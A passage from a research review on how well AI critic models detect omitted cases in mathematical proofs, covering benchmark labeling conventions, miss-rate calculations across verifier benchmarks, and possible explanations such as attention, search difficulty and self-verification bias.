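| Rejecting the proof for any reason | 100% |
| Naming the missing case | 100% |

If the critic also accepts 95% of sound proofs, its balanced F1 is 56 when it has to mark the last step, where the labels place the error, and 97 when it only has to name the missing case. A critic that objects to the last step of every one of these proofs because the wording is too informal would score 100% by position without noticing any missing cases.

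Comparing written reasons helps only if the comparison doesn't also depend on which step the critic marks. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong and colleagues had a second model compare each critique with the experts' comments. A match requires the same step and materially the same reason, so a critic that points to the wrong step is counted as missing the error. A full match earns 1 point, and correctly rejecting a proof without finding its first fatal error earns 0.5. On a literal reading of these rules, the critic in the example would average 0.7 and the critic that dislikes informal wording would get 0.5, so the scheme still ranks the two correctly.

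Real scores can't show how large this effect is. GPT-5 rejected 93.67% of the faulty solutions in *Hard2Verify* but identified the step that annotators marked as the first error in only 62.66%. That gap includes every type of error, and the two figures come from different prompts.

### Early slips that hide omissions

A first-error label can record only one fault. If a solver makes a trivial slip in an early step and then forgets a case, the label records the slip and not the missing case.

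This would have happened with the model's proof about the circle, whose fatal error, the missing existence proof, is in step 9. The experts also found a minor fault in step 5, where the model defined the curve's normal vector as pointing one way and then used a formula that assumes the opposite direction. The first-error label would therefore be step 5, and a critic would get full credit for noticing only the sign problem but none for noticing only the missing existence proof.

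If annotators mark omissions on the last step, the omissions are especially likely to go unrecorded, because any earlier error takes precedence. Suppose a nine-step proof omits a case, and each of the first eight steps has an independent 5% chance of containing some other error. The probability that the label records the omission is then 0.95⁸, or about 66%. At 10% per step, it is 43%. These rates are invented, but omissions will clearly go unrecorded more often in longer and sloppier solutions.

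In *ProcessBench*, many of the labeled errors in the two olympiad-level collections fall in steps 1 to 5, counting from zero, although the faulty solutions average almost nine steps. Models may go wrong early, but the same pattern would appear if early errors kept later omissions from being labeled. Labels that mark only the first error can't rule that out.

### Ways to record more, and their costs

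The obvious remedy is to label every step, which would give the model credit for correct work after a mistake. In one PRM800K solution, the model is finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. In the third step, it factors 200,000 as 2⁹ · 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ · 5⁵, and the labels stop there, leaving thirteen steps unlabeled. Eleven of those don't rely on the mistake, and they correctly factor 20! and explain how to find a common factor.

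Grading takes considerable labor. Pandit's team used 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, and the longest took up to four hours. At the average rate, 200 solutions take about 510 hours.

This effort helps less with omissions than it seems to. Pandit's annotators mark every step that depends on a mistake, even if the step's own reasoning is sound. Almost any serious early error will therefore cause the last step to be marked wrong, and a missing case is also marked there. As with the forgotten zero, the mark doesn't show which of the two the annotator found, so a reader can tell only from the written explanation.

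Kong's team calls its approach full-chain annotation. Experts read the entire proof and record the first fatal error, the position of any recoverable errors before it, and a comment on the argument as a whole. The team chose this approach because models often make minor slips before the error that invalidates the proof. It works well for the circle example, where the record contains both the sign problem and the missing existence proof.

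Annotating the full chain costs more than stopping at the first error, and it can still fail to record an omission. Experts don't have to list errors after the first fatal one, so if step 3 misapplies a theorem and step 8 omits a case, the numbered fields may show only step 3. The general comment might mention the missing case.

Experts also have to decide how serious each omission is, and reasonable rules conflict. Nie and colleagues tell their critic to flag a gap only if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader couldn't fill it by standard methods. But their list of gaps to flag includes an omitted parity case, which a competent reader can often supply in one line. Under INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a guide for people who grade model-written proofs, a proof loses one point out of seven for omitting an edge case that is easy to settle, and still counts as correct.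 Under Pandit's rule, the last step of the same proof would be marked wrong and the proof would count as incorrect.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes a prompt that lets the critic skip steps that rely on a critical error but tells it to keep checking independent parts, such as the other cases of a split. This should catch a second mistake inside another case, but it may not catch a missing case, because the step that gathers the cases relies on the faulty step and the critic can therefore skip it.

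Another approach is to record where the fault is separately from what it is. A table in *ProofFlow* (2025), which translates written proofs into formal ones, lists faults in human-written proofs with the original sentence, the type of error and a comment. One sentence uses the argument (angle) of a complex number z without saying that z isn't zero. The table labels the error "Missing Assumption", and the comment supplies the condition z ≠ 0.

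A second entry concerns the inequality (X · Y)² ≤ |X|²|Y|² for vectors X and Y. The usual proof expands |X + tY|², which is never negative, into |Y|²t² + 2(X · Y)t + |X|², a quadratic in t. A quadratic that is never negative can't have two distinct real zeros, so its discriminant is at most zero, which gives the inequality. But if Y = 0, the t² term vanishes and the expression isn't a quadratic. The repair is trivial because the inequality then becomes 0 ≤ 0. The table lists the sentence as an "Incomplete Argument" and names the case Y = 0.

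With a record like this, a benchmark could give credit to any critic that names Y = 0, whichever step it points to. Scoring would then require comparing free text, since one critic might write "Y = 0" and another "the polynomial may not be quadratic", and both would deserve credit. Models seem able to make such comparisons when experts have already described the fault. Kong's comparison model agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. However, an annotator who also overlooks the missing case will leave the field blank.

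INSAIT's graders give each proof a single score with written feedback, and may attach a note to a passage if they think it useful. They can describe a missing case in the feedback without marking a particular step wrong. But a single score can't train a critic to label steps, and a solver isn't told where to repair the proof unless the grader includes that in the feedback.

### Why benchmarks keep first-error labels

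One advantage of first-error labels is that an annotator can stop at the first error, while every alternative except a single overall grade requires more reading, more writing or both. A benchmark with a fixed budget can therefore include many more solutions, and *ProcessBench* has 17 times as many as *Hard2Verify*.

They also let annotators avoid deciding whether the steps after an error are correct, a question with no good answer. Zheng's team gives the example of a solver who calculates x = 2 when the right value is 3, then uses the 2 without making another mistake. The later steps are valid inferences from a false premise, so experts can reasonably disagree about how to label them. Pandit's team marks all such steps wrong, which is consistent but discards the difference between sound and unsound reasoning after a mistake.

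Finally, a single number makes results easy to compare. Both process reward models and prompted critics can give one, and *Hard2Verify* adopted the *ProcessBench* task partly to allow comparison between benchmarks. One process reward model scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. The much harder problems in *Hard2Verify* probably explain most of the drop, but the two benchmarks also have different rules for gaps, so their scores are less comparable than the shared format makes them seem.

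These advantages hold up well for errors of commission, where the solution itself determines which step is wrong. The position of an omission is partly a matter of convention, so a critic that hasn't been told the convention can lose credit for a correct diagnosis. A modest fix would be to keep the step number, state the placement rule in the critic's prompt, and add a short field for what is missing. Annotators would need to fill in that field only for solutions with an omission, though they would have to read past the first error to find one.

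## How often do critics miss omissions in mathematical proofs?

Most benchmarks report how many faulty proofs a critic accepts, without separating omissions from other errors. The most useful evidence on omissions comes from VerifierBench, which is part of *AdvancedMathBench*. Kong and colleagues used it to test critics on 888 proofs written by models. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 27% of the faulty proofs. The published counts imply that it missed between 7% and 31% of the incomplete arguments. That range is too wide to show whether omissions were harder for it to catch than other errors, but they can't have been much harder.

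### Quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a benchmark contains 200 faulty proofs, and the fault in 40 of them is an omission. A critic accepts 50 of the faulty proofs, including 20 of the 40 with omissions.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions as a share of all errors | 40 / 200 | 20% |
| Miss rate for any error | 50 / 200 | 25% |
| Omissions as a share of missed errors | 20 / 50 | 40% |
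| Miss rate for omissions | 20 / 40 | 50% |

This critic misses half of all omissions, although its overall miss rate is only 25%. The miss rate for omissions follows from the other quantities:

miss rate for omissions = (omissions' share of missed errors × miss rate for any error) / omissions' share of all errors

Here the formula gives 0.40 × 0.25 / 0.20 = 0.50. It works only if all the figures come from the same set of proofs, and published studies usually supply only one or two. The direct method is to classify every error before testing the critic, as Fox and colleagues did with clinical notes.

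### How common omissions are

Yang and colleagues recorded 1,994 logical errors in the route-planning proofs they analyzed, of which 210, or roughly one in ten, were missing edge cases. They separately recorded, as hallucinations, 626 errors in which a model omitted or contradicted a constraint given in the problem. They didn't distinguish omitted constraints from contradicted ones, so the full share of omissions could be considerably larger.

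The number of missing cases was highest when the solver models received the bound they had to prove but no supporting lemmas, and lowest when they also received the lemmas and a template for their reasoning.

These figures describe the models that wrote the proofs, but they also depend on GPT-5.2, the critic that first looked for errors. If it misses omissions more often than other errors, omissions will look rarer than they are. Suppose a quarter of all errors are omissions, and the critic finds 40% of the omissions and 80% of the other errors. Omissions would then make up only 0.10 / 0.70, or 14%, of the errors it finds.

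### Faulty olympiad solutions

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Annotators found a fault in 158 of the 200 solutions. The team then tested 29 critics, ten of which appear here:

| Critic | TNR, steps | TNR, whole solutions | False alarms, whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 93.7 | 14.3 |
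| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6 | 90.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 67.3 | 82.9 | 19.0 |
| o3 | 62.3 | 75.9 | 9.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7 | 79.7 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7 | 58.9 | 2.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36.5 | 47.5 | 2.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.6 | 35.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1 | 16.5 | 2.4 |

The weakest critics raise few false alarms because they accept almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B rejected only one of the 42 sound solutions, but it accepted 132 of the 158 faulty ones.

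Critics are better at identifying faulty solutions than faulty steps, because they need to object to only one step to mark a solution as faulty. If a solver makes an error in step 5 and uses it in steps 6 to 9, all five steps count as faulty. A critic that objects only to step 5 correctly marks the solution as faulty but misses the other four faulty steps.

GPT-5 accepted only ten of the faulty solutions, but its miss rate for omissions could still be high. If all ten were faulty because of an omission, the rate would be 31% with 32 such solutions in total and 63% with 16. Pandit's team doesn't give scores by type of error, so we can't rule out either rate.

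The team does describe one missed case in detail. The problem, from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for every real number α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers, so a solver has to rule out every other α. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote α as a whole number m plus a fraction β, then treated the case where m is odd and β is at least 2/3. The annotators objected that the proof ignored the case where m is even and β lies between 0 and 1/3. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step.

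The number α = 0.2 belongs to the ignored case, with m = 0. It isn't a solution, because at n = 5 the sum is 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which isn't a multiple of 5. The solver's conclusion about it is right, but the proof doesn't establish it. Seed-OSS-36B also accepted a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality for one input and then used it for all inputs.

Pandit's team chose both examples to illustrate a general leniency. Seed-OSS-36B accepted 83 of the 158 faulty solutions, so it would have missed some omissions even if they were no harder to catch than other errors. *LogicGraph* (2026), which uses logic puzzles, gives a similar example. Several model judges accepted a step that left out the rule connecting its premises to its conclusion, but a formal checker rejected it.

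### University-level proofs that are hard to judge

The proofs in VerifierBench come from course exams, doctoral qualifying exams, a student contest and textbooks. Kong's team had Intern-S2-Preview-35B check each proof several times and kept the plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. Critics should therefore miss more errors in VerifierBench than in an ordinary collection of proofs.

The table gives each critic's TNR twice, first for the verdict alone and then with the stated reason graded as well.

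| Critic | TPR | TNR, verdict | TNR, reason graded | Balanced F1, reason graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5, high setting | 78.4 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 63.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 50.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 43.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
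| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 | 46.4 |

The model gpt-oss-120b accepted 20% of the faulty solutions in *Hard2Verify* and 61% of those in VerifierBench. Its false alarm rate was also lower on VerifierBench, at 5% compared with 12%, so it was more lenient there overall. The benchmarks differ in their problems, prompts and selection of proofs, so a miss rate from one can't safely be applied to another.

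Grading critics on their reasons for rejecting a proof lowers their average true negative rate (TNR) by 12.3 points. A rejection for the wrong reason still earns half credit, so critics may have rejected as many as a quarter of the faulty proofs for the wrong reason. This matters a great deal for omissions because a critic can reject an incomplete proof over its notation without noticing the missing case.

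The drop varies widely between critics. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected few faulty proofs but lost only 2.9 points when its reasons were also judged. GPT-5.5 rejected nearly twice as many and lost 18.2 points. It also rejected 95 sound proofs, and Kong's team attributed 94 of these false alarms to excessive strictness. In many of them, it treated a conventional omission as a real gap. For example, it rejected a sound stability argument that used a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation.

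### Repeated readings

If a critic overlooks an error by chance, reading the proof again should help, but how much depends on how the verdicts are combined. With nine independent readings that each have a 30% chance of catching an error, a majority will catch it only 10% of the time, while at least one will catch it 96% of the time.

Pandit's team tried majority voting with gpt-oss-20B at its low reasoning setting, but combining up to 16 readings made almost no difference. Letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer worked better, raising its balanced F1 on steps from 61.5 at the low setting to 74.6 at the high one.

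Kong's team instead had its own trained critic read each proof eight times and accepted the proof only if every reading did. On 94 proofs held out from training, this raised the share of faulty proofs rejected (TNR) from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of correct proofs accepted (TPR) from 81.4% to 79.4%. All eight readings accepted 15% of the faulty proofs, compared with an average of 23% for one reading, so about two-thirds of the misses in a single reading came from proofs that the critic missed every time. If the readings had been independent, together they would have caught practically every faulty proof. The sample is small and includes all types of error, but it suggests that rereading wouldn't correct most misses.

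### Which errors the critics missed

Kong's team divides errors into four groups. Strategy errors include misreading the problem, and assumption errors include using a theorem outside its conditions. Reasoning errors range from unsupported leaps to miscalculations, while structural errors cover incomplete arguments and references to the wrong step. The team classified the error in each faulty proof that two of the critics accepted:

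| Type of error | Missed by GPT-5.5 | Missed by Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified logical leap | 51 | 100 |
| Miscalculation | 15 | 32 |
| Incomplete argument | 14 | 45 |
| Misread problem | 11 | 33 |
| Reference to the wrong step | 11 | 14 |
| False mathematical claim | 5 | 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 3 | 6 |
| All other types | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

Incomplete arguments account for 12.5% of GPT-5.5's misses and 17.9% of Intern's. The largest category by far is the unjustified leap, where the critic fails to question a claim that the proof states but doesn't adequately support.

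The table doesn't include the incomplete arguments that the critics caught, so it doesn't give miss rates directly. But both critics read the same proofs, so the table does put an upper limit on GPT-5.5's miss rate. Intern missed 45 incomplete arguments, so VerifierBench contains at least 45. GPT-5.5 missed 14, so its miss rate is at most 14/45, or 31%.

GPT-5.5's miss rate for incomplete arguments also has a lower limit. Intern caught about 160 faulty proofs. If all of them were incomplete arguments, the benchmark would contain about 205 incomplete arguments, and GPT-5.5 would have missed 14 of them, or 7%. Both limits assume that a proof gets the same label whichever critic missed it. The range is wide, but GPT-5.5 missed 27% of all faulty proofs, and the upper limit puts its miss rate for incomplete arguments at most four percentage points higher. For Intern, the same reasoning gives a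 range from 22% to 100%, so weaker critics could still have a serious problem with omissions.

The category of incomplete arguments doesn't match omissions exactly, since it also covers proofs that stop early. In the team's example, a proof takes limits of a distribution function at two points without checking that the function is continuous there. The category for misread problems also includes some lost cases, as in the proof about |x| > M, and the one for misapplied theorems includes theorems used without checking their conditions. Adding both categories to the incomplete arguments gives 26 misses for GPT-5.5 and 79 for Intern. The upper limit for GPT-5.5 on this broader group is 26 / 79, or 33%, so the result hardly changes.

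It would be a mistake to fill in the missing total from the team's other benchmark, ProverBench, which tests how well models write proofs. Putting GPT-5.5's share of incomplete arguments there, 1 in 94, into the formula gives

0.125 × 0.267 / 0.0106 ≈ 3.1

or a miss rate of about 310%, which is impossible. VerifierBench must contain a much higher share of incomplete arguments. ProverBench may also undercount them, since an automatic critic decides which of its proofs have failed. If that critic overlooks a missing case, the proof counts as a success and never enters the error analysis.

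Kong and colleagues point out that reasoning and structural errors make up nearly 90% of the misses, and conclude that critics struggle when they must examine an argument as a whole. The counts only partly support this, because those two groups also include miscalculations, false claims and wrong references, which a critic can find by checking one step. Unsupported leaps, circular reasoning and incomplete arguments make up 61% of GPT-5.5's misses. A reader can't tell whether these errors are hard to detect or just frequent without knowing how common they are among the proofs GPT-5.5 rejected.

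### Missing prerequisites planted in sound solutions

In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) compared types of error more directly. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to introduce one chosen kind of error. In 756 of the 6,216 items, the solution lacks a premise, assumption or condition that it needs. Another 757 contain statements that contradict established facts. Because the two sets are similar in size and come from the same source, comparing them is fairer than comparing errors that arose naturally in different proofs.

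| Who judged the steps | Missing prerequisites | Factual errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary models | 61.6 | 72.4 | 10.8 |
| Open process reward models | 54.4 | 61.5 | 7.1 |
| Open general-purpose models | 51.2 | 56.4 | 5.2 |
| People | 81.6 | 84.8 | 3.2 |

All four proprietary models scored lower on missing prerequisites than on factual errors, and their average for missing prerequisites was the lowest of the nine categories. People found the two types almost equally easy. The human scores come from only 50 items per category, so the small difference between them could be due to chance.

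These scores combine one F1 score for finding wrong steps with another for recognizing correct ones, so they are not detection rates. A critic can lose points by raising false alarms, and a score of 61.6 doesn't mean that the models missed 38% of the missing prerequisites.

The categories also overlap. The definition of a factual error includes claims that ignore an important restriction on a theory, and the category for missing prerequisites also covers mistaken prerequisites. GPT-4o changed the written steps, leaving an average of 2.5 faulty steps per item in the prerequisite category. A critic could often find the fault by questioning the claims in those steps, which isn't possible when a solver omits a case without saying so.

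Despite those problems, Song and colleagues' results are the clearest sign in mathematics that critics handle missing conditions worse than false statements. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since. Results on VerifierBench suggest it may have, since GPT-5.5 missed 69% fewer incomplete arguments than Intern did and 55% fewer errors overall.

### Right answers with incomplete reasoning

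In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) removed incorrect solutions so that they could compare the style of correct ones. They used gpt-oss-120b to check first that each final answer matched the key, then that every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. On a sample of 200 solutions, they compared its judgments with GPT-5.4's and inspected the 17 disagreements by hand.

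The filter wrongly accepted ten solutions, all of which left out an important reasoning step. This does not establish that omissions are the hardest errors to catch, because the answer check had already removed solutions with wrong answers. Many errors of commission lead to a wrong answer, so probably only a small share of them reached the completeness check. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of incomplete solutions the filter caught.

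The inspection also could not catch omissions that both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4 overlooked, because nobody looked at solutions on which the two models agreed. Petrov and colleagues note that most of the ten solutions used an approach that could plausibly lead to a full proof. This makes the ten less troubling as a sample for studying style, but the same misses would matter more in training.

A critic can notice an omission without changing the grade. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares human and model graders on university-level proofs. When solvers had to define the dual of a graph drawn in the plane, the model graders deducted too little for a missing fundamental assumption. In another solution, a construction failed whenever q was less than p, and GPT-5.2 Pro identified the flaw. But the paper describes a pattern in which model graders identify a fatal error and still award generous partial credit.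 Someone who uses only the score, for example to choose among several proofs, wouldn't benefit from the correct diagnosis.

### Results from theoretical computer science

Two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 report more encouraging results. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 reads each proof in three separate runs, without a reference solution. An author checked ten of the proofs it accepted and found all ten correct. With such a small sample, however, up to 26% of the accepted proofs could still be faulty, at 95% confidence.

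The result also depends on the quality of the original proofs. If 90% of the candidates were correct, ten proofs accepted by a critic that accepted everything would all be correct about 35% of the time. Measuring a miss rate would have required starting with proofs known to be faulty.

For *TCS-BENCH* (2026), experts labeled 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs, which the team used to design its critic's prompt. According to *TCSAlgBench*, the resulting critic agreed with expert judgments more than 90% of the time. That figure may be too high if the team measured it on those same proofs.

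The team also had different models critique each other's proofs. A randomly chosen correct proof scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 85% to 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments of its own proofs were less useful for ranking, because 93.4% of its acceptances were unanimous. On VerifierBench, where it read proofs by various models, it accepted 51% of the faulty ones.

Both benchmarks pool all types of error, so neither gives a miss rate for omissions. Unlike the critics in VerifierBench, the critic in *TCS-BENCH* had a reference proof to compare with the candidate. This could help especially with omissions, because the reference proof may include a case that the candidate omits.

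## Why is an absence harder to detect than a written mistake?

Proof benchmarks don't clearly show how much harder omissions are to catch than other errors, but the difference is large in simpler tasks where researchers add or delete the items themselves. There are four plausible explanations, and more than one could be right. A model's attention may have nothing to act on where text is missing. Finding a missing item requires a search rather than just a yes-or-no judgment about a written one. The critic may overlook the same case that the author did. It may also have been told to check whether each step is true, but not whether the steps together are enough.

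### Attention has nothing to act on

Most language models are transformers, which process text with a mechanism called attention. At each position, the model assigns weights that add up to 1 to the earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to combine information from those tokens. A deleted line has no tokens, so it can't receive any weight.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) suggested this explanation in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* for why models do badly on an apparently easy task. They gave 14 models poems, sequences of numbers and sets of code changes, each with a copy missing about 10% of its lines or numbers, and asked them to list what had been removed. A simple program could compare the two texts and get everything right, but the best model, Gemini-2.5-flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71.2 out of 100, and GPT-4.1 averaged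 49.3. Models from 2025 still hold the top places on the project's page, so newer ones may do better.

Fu's team also tried the reverse task with three of the models, inserting lines instead of deleting them:

| Task | Claude-3.7-Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, deletions | 73.5 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Poems, insertions | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Code, deletions | 35.7 | 31.3 | 29.0 |
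| Code, insertions | 97.1 | 92.1 | 86.2 |

The average difference is 57 points, but the comparison favours insertions. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, so a model could spot them as out of place without comparing the two texts. Plausible lines in the poet's own style would have been a fairer test.

When the team varied the share of deleted lines, models tended to score lower on documents with fewer deletions. That's discouraging, because a faulty proof may lack only one case. Part of the effect could come from the scoring, though, which penalizes lines that a model wrongly lists as missing. A model that finds every missing line but wrongly lists five others scores 80 if ten lines were missing and 95 if fifty were.

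To test the attention explanation, the team put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude-3.7-Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama-4-Maverick. A row of underlines also raised scores, but by less.

Fu and colleagues argue that the marker helps because it gives the model something to attend to. But it also shows how many lines are missing and where, so it might help by making the search easier. The model can find the line before each marker in the original and copy out the next one. GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 52.1 with the markers in place, so having nothing to attend to can't be its only problem. Markers couldn't help a critic find gaps in a proof, because someone would already have to know where the gaps are to place them.

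Attention can also detect some absences. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes an internal signal that a particular token switches on, unless the word "twitter" also appears and draws attention away from that token. Suppose that token has an attention score of 2 and the only other token has a score of 0. Weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the first token gets 88% of the attention. Adding "twitter" with a score of 4 cuts that share to 12%. If the signal is on, later parts of the model can use it as evidence that "twitter" is absent.

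A model can detect that a word is missing if it has learned to respond to that word's presence. But to notice a case missing from an unfamiliar proof, the critic first has to work out which cases the proof needs.

### Finding a missing item takes a search

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compared the two kinds of error. They gave a model a definition, an example sentence and a proposed list of every word with that meaning, and asked which words to remove and which to add. The correct lists came from WordNet, a database of English synonyms. Each of the 240 items had three versions: the correct list, the list with two wrong words added, and the list with two correct words deleted.

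| Critic | Wrong words caught | Deleted words recovered | Words added per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught wrong words six to seven times as often as they recovered deleted ones. The largest model narrowed the ratio to 2.3, but it also added an average of more than five words to lists that needed none. WordNet omits some real synonyms, so a few of these additions may have been right. A proof critic that behaved this way would still report several missing cases in the average sound proof.

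The same thing happened with a stronger critic, GPT-5.1. It caught 85.8% of the wrong words and recovered 56.9% of the deleted ones, which looks much more balanced, but it also added at least one word to 84.2% of the correct lists.

Chen and colleagues argue that the difference has a logical basis. They call a wrong item on the list a witness, and the reviewer can expose the mistake by testing that item once. A missing item provides no witness, so the reviewer has to think of the item before testing it.

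Suppose a solver claims that 2 is the only whole number meeting some condition. A reviewer who can test any number without error tries every number from 0 to 10 and finds that only 2 works. The results would be the same if the true solutions were 2 and 17. However many numbers the reviewer tests, an untested one could still be a solution unless some other fact rules it out. As Yin notes, sampling and statistical thresholds have the same limit.

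This argument applies to human reviewers as much as to models. It shows only that a reviewer can't rule out an omission by testing a few candidates. The reviewer might still think of 17 and find what is missing.

In mathematics, another fact often limits the possibilities. The equation x² = 3x is quadratic, so it has at most two solutions, and a reviewer who has confirmed 0 and 3 knows the list is complete. Every whole number leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, so a reviewer can check a split by remainders against those three cases. The search is therefore much easier for a routine case split than for synonyms. It's hardest in problems such as "find every function", where proving that there are no other solutions may be most of the work.

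If critics mostly remove things, repeated review makes an answer more accurate without making it more complete. Suppose a question has ten right answers, and a list contains eight of them and four wrong ones. Removing the wrong answers raises the share of correct entries from 67% to 100%, but two right answers are still missing. Chen's team saw signs of this in a system that wrote school test questions and reviewed its own answer keys. Errors in the keys included 316 omissions and 33 wrong inclusions. The ratio is unreliable because the evaluator that classified the errors repeated its own failing verdicts on this type of question only 25% of the time, but finding more omissions than wrong inclusions is consistent with the argument.

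Models can fail this search even when they can state what to look for. In a separate experiment, Chen's team showed models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked for every word that met the rule. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 0.26 out of 1. It scored 0.60 when it judged the words one at a time, and 0.999 when it wrote the rule as a line of code for a computer to apply.

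### The critic may overlook the same case as the author

Suppose an author overlooks a certain case in 30% of proofs. If the critic also overlooks it 30% of the time, independently of the author, both miss it in 9% of proofs. If the critic instead overlooks it in 80% of the proofs where the author did, both miss it in 24%. Shared oversights seem most likely when the author and the critic are the same model.

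Models have trouble recognizing their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the judge's own. A judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

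One possible reason is that seeing an answer inclines a model to agree with it. To test this, Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79% of cases it still gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one, so solving the problem afresh isn't an independent check.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern across 37 models and nine sets of problems, including mathematics and logic. They measured the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers a critic accepted. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or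 their own family.

Shared errors may not explain all of this. In 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers, Lu and colleagues found signs that the model had already checked its work while solving the problem, which leaves less for a second check to find.

The evidence from proofs is weaker. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs for open problems, reports that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even in a separate call that didn't include its earlier reasoning. The developers therefore made the checking stage more independent.

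Pandit and colleagues had three models critique proofs written by the same three models, and the results were mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at finding errors in its own proofs, as this explanation predicts. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's errors may simply have been harder to find. All three critics, including Claude Sonnet 4, found errors most easily in Claude Sonnet 4's proofs. The ability of the model that wrote the proof may matter more here than whether it is also the critic.

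Most of these results concern wrong answers or errors in general, not missing cases. A direct test would collect proofs in which a model really forgot a case, then compare how often that model and an unrelated one notice the omission, but none of these experiments does that. The closest is another result from Chen and colleagues, who had models write the same list ten times and combined the attempts. The combined lists contained at most 55% of the correct items, so each model kept leaving out many of the same items.

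### Every step can be true without the steps being enough

Checking each line of a proof for falsehood can miss an omitted case. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system in which many models work together on research problems, therefore reviews each proof in two rounds. Reviewers first check the parts separately. Others then read the original problem and the complete proof together, looking for faults that don't belong to any one part, such as an omitted case or a conclusion that doesn't match the problem. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers accept it.

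Sun argues the opposite, that reading a proof as one long text often hides its gaps. Sun's critic tries to expand each step into a fuller derivation that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. If it can't, it treats the failure as a sign of a gap. For example, a proof that n² always leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3 might omit the case where n leaves remainder 2. Expanding the proof's last step should lead the critic to the missing case. The critic might then report the gap, or it might do the easy calculation itself and accept the step.

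The two approaches are compatible, because the question used to check a solution matters more than how much text the critic reads at once. The last step is true but doesn't follow from the earlier steps, so checking only whether it is true misses the gap. A critic can check whether each step follows, one step at a time, as long as it can see the earlier steps. It also needs the original problem when a solution stops before stating the full theorem. Even a strict step-by-step check with the proof assistant Lean can miss an omitted case if a model writes the formal statements, because, as Yin points out, the model then also determines which cases they cover.

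In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), models given a narrow task left out safety-critical signals that they reported when asked an open question. The researchers attribute the omissions to the task's effect on what the models report, not to a limit on how much they can attend to. A critic told to check each step might likewise fail to report a missing case that it would mention if asked for any problem with the proof. This is an analogy and would need to be tested on proofs.

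### What the explanations predict

The explanations differ on what should help a critic find a missing case:

| Explanation | Longer reasoning | A different critic model | A supplied list of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
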